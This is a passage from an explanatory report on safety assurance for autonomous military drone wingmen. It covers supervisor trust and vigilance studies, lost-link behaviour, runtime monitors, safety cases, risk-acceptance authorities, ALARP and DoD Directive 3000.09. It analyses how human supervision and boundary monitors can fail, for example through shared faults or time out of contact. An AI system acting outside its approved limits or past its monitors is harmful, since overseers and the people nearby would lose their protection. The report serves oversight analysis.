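Scielzo and Lin found that people adjust their trust to the quality of the recommendations they receive. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.8 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.4 in missions with mostly bad ones. However, participants learned after each decision whether the target had been real. In combat, a pilot may not find out for hours, if ever, and so would have much less evidence for judging the recommendations.

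Participants also formed their opinion early in each mission and did not significantly change it when the quality of the advice changed. That would be dangerous if a planner performed perfectly over open sea and then badly in a narrow corridor. The finding needs to be replicated, though, because the paper's design table and its account of the results contradict each other on which mission started with good advice and when that advice turned bad.

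In another simulator study, 13 fighter pilots watched four drones for errors and chose one of them to strike a ground target. One unreliable drone did not lower their trust in the others, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Continuing to trust the others is right when the fault is a broken sensor on one aircraft, but not when the fault may lie in a planner that all four share. If one jet turns towards the boundary in that case, the other three may do the same in similar conditions.

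Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues warned in 2023 that busy operators may rely more heavily on a system that has not been shown to be reliable. Reducing their workload is not a complete solution, because attention also lapses when nothing happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. The cockpit missions described above lasted 15 to 45 minutes, so they provide little evidence about supervision several hours into a quiet patrol.

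### Explanations, confidence scores and training

A common proposal is for the software to explain what it is doing. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators did several computer tasks at once, and automation took over one of the tasks at busy moments. Only some sessions included a display of what the automation was doing and why.

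The explanations increased the aviators' workload and did not significantly increase their trust. The aviators also understood and anticipated the situation better without them. The study tested only one display design on a desktop task, so explanations may still help in other settings. The results suggest that a supervisor with 25 seconds to act needs a short instruction, such as "turn left now", and can read the reasons later. Vogl and colleagues recommend offering explanations on demand or only in certain phases of flight.

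They also found that aviators relied on the automation more appropriately when they agreed to each handover than when it took over without their consent. This is a difficulty for runtime monitors such as the invented jet's, which cannot wait for consent 5 kilometres from the boundary. Designers could still ask for consent in routine handovers, such as a change of task, and keep forced takeovers for emergencies.

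Confidence displays have a different weakness in that the score may be wrong. In Scielzo and Lin's bad missions, the score misled people. Before giving supervisors such a score, developers should check that it is calibrated, meaning that about 180 of every 200 routes scored at 90 per cent turn out to be safe. They would have to repeat the check for narrow corridors and strong winds, because a score that is right on average can still be far too high in the cases that matter.

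Training has produced better results. Between their two flights, 18 of the French aircrew spent 45 minutes practising the target judgements on an ordinary computer, with feedback after each of 160 attempts. The other 22 did not practise.

| | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers a day later | Response time before | Response time a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
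| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

The training halved errors in under an hour, which is a large gain for so little time. But it used the same kind of question as the test, and one day is too short to show whether the skill lasts. The trained aircrew still got a quarter of their answers wrong. Supervisors who misjudged a quarter of the jet's crossing routes would allow one breach per 4,000 hours, or 25 times the limit.

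Self-reported workload fell by about the same amount in both groups, although performance improved far more in one than in the other. A programme that measured only its supervisors' self-reported workload would have missed the benefit of the training, and might also miss a drop in performance.

Designers can also try to direct a pilot's attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, gave pilots other combat tasks while software appeared to fly their aircraft through live air-combat manoeuvres. The pilots performed better and reported less workload when a system helped them divide their attention. They also trusted the software more, which is an improvement only if it was reliable enough to justify that trust. Unlike the supervisor of a distant drone, these pilots were sitting in the aircraft they had to monitor and could feel it move.

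### What the aircraft does when the link fails

When the aircraft loses its link, it follows instructions that people approved before take-off. For the invented jet, the airworthiness authority would approve the lost-link software as part of the aircraft's configuration. The commander would choose a route and holding area for each mission, and the airspace controllers would agree to keep other traffic clear of them.

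| What the jet does alone | Main advantage | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continues its task | The mission survives jamming | Nobody can correct a mistake until the link returns |
| Circles in a holding area | Controllers know where it is, and the link may return | It runs low on fuel |
| Flies home on a checked route | The force gets the aircraft back | Controllers may have closed that airspace since take-off |
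| Ends the flight at a chosen site | It cannot wander towards people | The force may lose the aircraft, and the site may no longer be empty |

Under the Department of Defense's definitions, the person in command of an uncrewed system can withdraw the software's authorisation to control it. But a jet that has lost its link would not receive the withdrawal. The original authorisation therefore needs to limit how long the jet may act alone, where it may go and what it may do, including whether it may release a weapon.

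An aircraft that flies home when it loses its link needs little judgement while it is alone. Combat aircraft may need to keep working, because an enemy could otherwise end their mission by jamming the link. *GURU* describes how DARPA's CODE programme had one commander supervise several aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. Aircraft that keep working without a link need a safeguard besides supervision. If the invented jet's link is down for 1 per cent of its flight hours, the planner will order one crossing route per 100,000 hours with nobody watching. Without a monitor, those routes alone would use up the jet's whole limit, even if the supervisor were perfect. If jamming cuts the link for half of the flight hours, the rate rises to one per 2,000 hours, which is 50 times the limit. It could be worse still if the jamming also affects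 navigation.

There is also a risk when the link returns, because the supervisor has to work out where the jet has been, what it has done and whether its orders are still valid, and the jet may be only seconds from the boundary. Tests that cut the link should therefore continue until the supervisor has correctly taken charge again.

### Situations that no specification foresaw

Supporters of human supervision could reply that these calculations cover only the hazards engineers thought of. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planning software typically weighs only factors its designers identified in advance, each with a fixed importance. They propose letting the operator adjust the software's goals during the mission. If the invented jet's supervisor heard over the radio that a rescue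 helicopter had entered the area, the supervisor could keep the jet away even without a rule about rescue helicopters.

Vogl and colleagues cite the 1969 Moon landing, when Neil Armstrong took manual control from the automated descent system and may have prevented a crash. This is a strong case for keeping a capable person involved, but Armstrong was aboard, could see the ground through a window and had trained extensively for that landing. People also remember successful rescues more readily than interventions that made things worse.

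Human judgement is most credible as a safeguard when the supervisor has time to use it. The boundary monitor would not intervene if a jet circled inside its airspace until it ran out of fuel. A supervisor who checked on the jet every 10 minutes during its last half-hour of fuel would have three chances to notice the problem. If each check missed it one time in ten, and the misses were independent, all three checks would fail once in 1,000 cases. The misses might not be independent, because someone who has misread the fuel display once may misread it again, so a programme would have to test for that too. It could do so with a few hundred simulated flights, and the supervisor would have minutes rather than seconds to judge the situation correctly.

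## How officials weigh the evidence and accept the risk

By the time a drone is ready for service, its programme may have simulator trials of supervisors, thousands of flight hours, a proof about the runtime monitor and years of development records. No formula adds these together, so engineers combine them in a safety case. A named official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

### A safety case for the airspace limit

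A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the jet breaches its airspace no more than once per 100,000 flight hours". An argument divides this into smaller claims and explains why they are enough to establish it. Engineers support each smaller claim with evidence and write down the assumptions they make. A good case also records counter-evidence, meaning anything that casts doubt on a claim, and the engineers' answer to it.

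The hazard analysis for the invented jet allotted half of the permitted breaches to bad routes from the planner and half to everything else. A safety case could follow the same division:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Counter-evidence to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner orders a crossing route no more than once per 1,000 hours | 3,000 flight hours without one | The test flights resembled service | Few of those hours were in narrow corridors |
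| The monitor stops at least 995 in 1,000 crossing routes | A proof of the turning distance, and 600 bad routes stopped in ground tests | The tests included strong winds and false positions as often as they occur in service | Missiles under the wings would limit the jet's angle of bank |
| The planner and the monitor fail independently | Separate receivers and computers, and tests that corrupt one at a time | Engineers have found everything the two share | Both use the boundary that the ground crew loads |
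| Everything else causes no more than one breach per 200,000 hours | Hazard analysis, lost-link tests, and a check that all parts hold the same boundary | The list of causes is nearly complete | A crew once loaded an old map in training |

The weakest step is the claim that the planner and the monitor fail independently, which reviewers have to judge mainly from the design. If a shared error defeats both on 1 in 100 crossing routes, bad routes alone cause one breach per 67,000 hours, which is more than the limit allows for all causes combined.

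The top claim is also less certain than the best-supported claims under it. Testers can have 95 per cent confidence in each of the first two claims, but their confidence that both are true could be as low as 90 per cent. Nobody has a comparable figure for the other two claims, so an official who accepts this case relies on judgement as well as measurement.

### Whether safety cases expose errors

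BAE Systems prepared the safety case for the Nimrod patrol aircraft lost in 2006. It did this work for the Ministry of Defence before the accident, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had missed the design flaws that created the risk of fire, and that it had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open when it handed over the work. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the analysis into a paperwork exercise.

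Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues' template partly meets this recommendation, because it lists reasons to doubt each claim.

In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and their colleagues examined three real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning in all of them. This partly supports the use of safety cases, because outsiders could find the faults only in an argument that someone had written down. But Greenwell's team was looking for fallacies, whereas a reviewer employed by the programme may have less time and less reason to find them.

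Haddon-Cave studied Nimrod because it ended in disaster, so this single example does not show how many errors safety cases catch before an accident. Controlled experiments on this are scarce. A force could test its own reviewers by planting known errors in a practice safety case and counting how many they find.

### Who may accept the risk

In the United States, the official who may accept a risk depends on its rating:

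| Risk | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The head of acquisition for the service | Yes |
| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | No |

The hypothetical jet's airspace risk is Serious, so a programme executive officer can accept it. But if the developers cannot complete the required analysis of the planner's code, the software rules rate the planner's contribution to the risk as High, and the head of acquisition must decide whether to accept it.

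An operating limit can change which official may accept a risk. Suppose the jet may fly only over an empty sea range, where one breach in 100,000 is fatal instead of one in 1,000. The probability of a fatal breach during the jet's life drops from 5 in 100,000 to 5 in 10 million. That makes the risk Medium, so the programme manager can accept it. The head of acquisition would still have to decide on the missing code analysis, because the software rating depends on the severity of the worst possible accident, not its probability.

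For the invented jet, a flight release might specify the planner version, require a working monitor and prohibit flight in corridors narrower than 15 kilometres. A type certificate approves a design more generally, and a separate certificate confirms that each aircraft conforms to that design.

In Britain, a release to service sets out what an aircraft type may do, and can note which permissions rest on limited evidence. Duty holders then decide whether to allow flying within those limits. They sit at three levels, typically a station commander, a more senior officer in the operating command, and the head of the service. A duty holder who cannot reduce a risk enough has to refer it upwards or stop the flying.

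Programmes can also ask to depart from a rule. The Military Aviation Authority distinguishes temporary waivers from lasting exemptions. Either can excuse an aircraft from a regulation, but the hazard remains and a duty holder still has to accept it.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British duty holders must reduce risk to life until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway. An employer can refuse a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Some risks are intolerable however difficult or expensive they are to reduce. Britain's workplace safety regulator suggests an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public.

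Suppose a British force flies 400 of the invented jets for a total of 3 million hours over 25 years. If the fleet exactly met the fixed target, it would be expected to have 30 breaches and 0.03 fatal accidents. If each accident killed 150 people, the expected number of deaths would be 4.5. A second position receiver that halved the risk would prevent 2.25 of those expected deaths. If the force values preventing a death at £2 million, the receiver is worth £4.5 million.

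| Cost of the receiver per jet | Cost for the fleet | Cost compared with benefit | Does the fixed target require it? | Does ALARP require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £2 million | 0.4 times | No | Yes |
| £50,000 | £20 million | 4.4 times | No | Arguable |
| £500,000 | £200 million | 44 times | No | Probably not |

The jet already meets its safety target, so a force that uses only the target does not have to reduce the risk further. ALARP still requires the force to add the receiver, because it is cheap. But ALARP could also permit a jet that does not meet the target, if its risk is tolerable and every improvement is too expensive.

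ALARP is harder to apply to learned software because a safeguard's benefit depends on the estimated risk, which is harder to pin down for such software. If the true breach rate is ten times the estimate, the £500,000 receiver costs only 4.4 times its benefit, and rejecting it becomes debatable rather than clearly justified.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

An armed jet in the United States must also comply with Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive's testing requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Programmes must verify the hardware and software, run repeated cyber tests, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram AI components with new data.

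The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets no numerical pass mark. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also points to a lack of specific testing protocols for AI. A programme could therefore meet every testing requirement and still have to decide for itself how many failures to accept.

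Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews as well:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows people to exercise it over the use of force | Demonstrations show that trained people can exercise it |
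| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Four kinds of weapon need neither review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, and engage only equipment.
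- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, and engage only equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A drone wingman that attacks only the targets its supervisor has picked therefore needs neither review, although the testing rules still apply. Adding a mode in which the drone picks its own targets would normally trigger both reviews. The drone might still be exempt if that mode only shoots down missiles aimed at the drone and the supervisor can stop it.

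"Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. An armed drone could therefore take part in a large exercise before its fielding review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section.

A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that many colleagues wrongly thought it banned autonomous weapons, and that such myths made these weapons harder to develop. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to serious ethical and legal concerns.

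### An update that has not appeared

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive, due on 3 September. The Department of Defense does not appear to have published it by early December. It may have issued an update privately, but no changes are confirmed, and programmes appear to be working under the 2023 text.

CSIS has made the most far-reaching public proposal, which would expand the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. A drone might attack only the targets assigned to it, while a program in a command centre chose those targets without human involvement. Officials who looked only at the drone could mistake it for semi-autonomous. Under CSIS's definition, the program would also need review.

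### Changes after delivery

Approval covers a particular system and use, so later changes can require another review. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially". Officials might disagree about whether retraining a neural network without changing its structure counts as a new algorithm or as new data.

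The testing rules require programmes to show, after initial operational testing, that software changes have not degraded critical safety features. Programmes must also identify new operating states and test them if the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation requires it. For the invented jet, "continue the task without a link" would be a new state. Testers may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system if a change affects how it can move between states, for example by letting the jet leave its holding area without the supervisor's permission.

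Retraining the planner also affects evidence about parts that nobody changed. Suppose the old planner orders one crossing route per 1,000 hours, and 0.5 per cent of those routes are in winds too strong for the monitor. If the monitor misses all of those and stops the rest, there is one breach per 200,000 hours. The new planner orders half as many crossing routes, but 5 per cent of them are in such winds:

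(1 ÷ 2,000) × 0.05 = 1 breach per 40,000 hours

The new planner makes half as many mistakes but causes five times as many breaches. The monitor is unchanged and its proof is still valid, but its measured success rate depended on which mistakes the old planner made. Engineers updating the safety case therefore need to recheck the monitor's evidence too.

Officials also need records of what changed. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules in force since 8 September 2026 require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Programmes must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help an investigator trace a fault, but they would not show that a reviewer had understood the change. The rules also tell programmes to reuse existing software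 where they can, although each new aircraft still needs its own evidence.

Before approving an autonomous weapon for fielding, the senior reviewers must verify that a system exists to detect changes in the weapon's environment, inputs and use. However, when Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

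Some of those projects were at an early stage, when such plans may reasonably be unfinished. The sample is also too small to describe the Pentagon as a whole, and the report does not show what happens in drone wingman projects. But for a system already in service, not knowing who monitors it would be a serious gap in the safety case.

### Project Agincourt and the Pentagon's reorganisation

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth created a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems in mid-2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*. On 30 September, he launched Project Agincourt, which is to turn the services' separate drone efforts into an Autonomous Warfare Command. A law firm's guide in the National Law Review expects the work to fall to these organisations:

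| Task | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Technology development and developmental testing | The portfolio manager for uncrewed systems |
| Operational testing, training and deployment | A joint task force for autonomous warfare |
| Most purchases | The military services |

The portfolio manager will also try a buying process that brings operators, developers and manufacturers together and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. This could improve the evidence, because operators might notice an unrealistic test scenario that an engineer would miss. But a task force that must both test and deploy a drone has a reason to avoid results that would delay deployment.

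Neither this guide nor later reporting on the project's deadlines describes any change to airworthiness approval or to which officials may accept risk. It is unclear how the new task force will work with the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or whether the drone wingmen will move to the new command.

A Senate proposal, which the House has not agreed to, would go further by giving such a command its own operational test authority. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in November that negotiators were still working on a compromise defence bill, and that the House and Senate versions would both expire if Congress did not finish by 3 January 2027. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* called support for the command uncertain.

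The project's leaders are continuing anyway. Their memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, and says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they plan to propose a commander by 7 January. If the secretary relies on delegation, officials will need to know which testing and approval powers have moved. Otherwise, a drone could reach a unit unchecked because each office assumed another had checked it.

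### Delay and independent checks

Supporters of faster approval argue that waiting also puts people at risk. CSIS describes the rescue of a two-person F-15E crew shot down over Iran in April 2026, which involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. An uncrewed jet would not have needed that rescue. CSIS also warns that Russia is learning from the autonomous systems it uses in Ukraine, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It still wants forces to evaluate the software, by experimenting in training and exercises and assessing where it fails.

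Hegseth has applied similar reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo, signed on 28 September, in which he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials must reuse relevant test results from other services, and must give interim approval when testing shows low or manageable risk. If an official does not respond to a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The memo does not cover drone wingmen, but it shows how a similar policy for them might work.

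People who want stronger checks argue that untested weapons may not work. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that "responsible AI" should mean the same as operationally effective AI. On this view, testing helps crews learn what a system cannot do before they depend on it.

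There is also evidence that oversight is understaffed. The GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Senator Jack Reed, who is now in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, called that decision reckless. All this suggests less capacity to check systems, but it does not show that an unsafe aircraft has passed as a result.

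A rough calculation shows why the two sides can disagree. Suppose drone wingmen would save two pilots a month in a war, so 12 more pilots would die during six more months of testing. If those tests had a 1 in 10 chance of finding a fault that would otherwise destroy an airliner with 150 people aboard, they would save 15 lives on average. The case for testing would be much stronger in peacetime and much weaker in a war zone with no airliners.

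Operating limits can reduce the conflict. A force could send the drones to the war zone under an interim approval and keep them out of civil airspace until testing is finished. The approval would need an expiry date and an official outside the operating unit who could withdraw it, because commanders who come to depend on the drones may be reluctant to give them up.

A 30-day deadline is more reasonable for reviewing evidence than for producing it. Flying ten of the hypothetical jets for a month would reveal very little about rare breaches, so an official who approved the jet at that point would be relying almost entirely on its design, its monitor and the limits on where it could fly.
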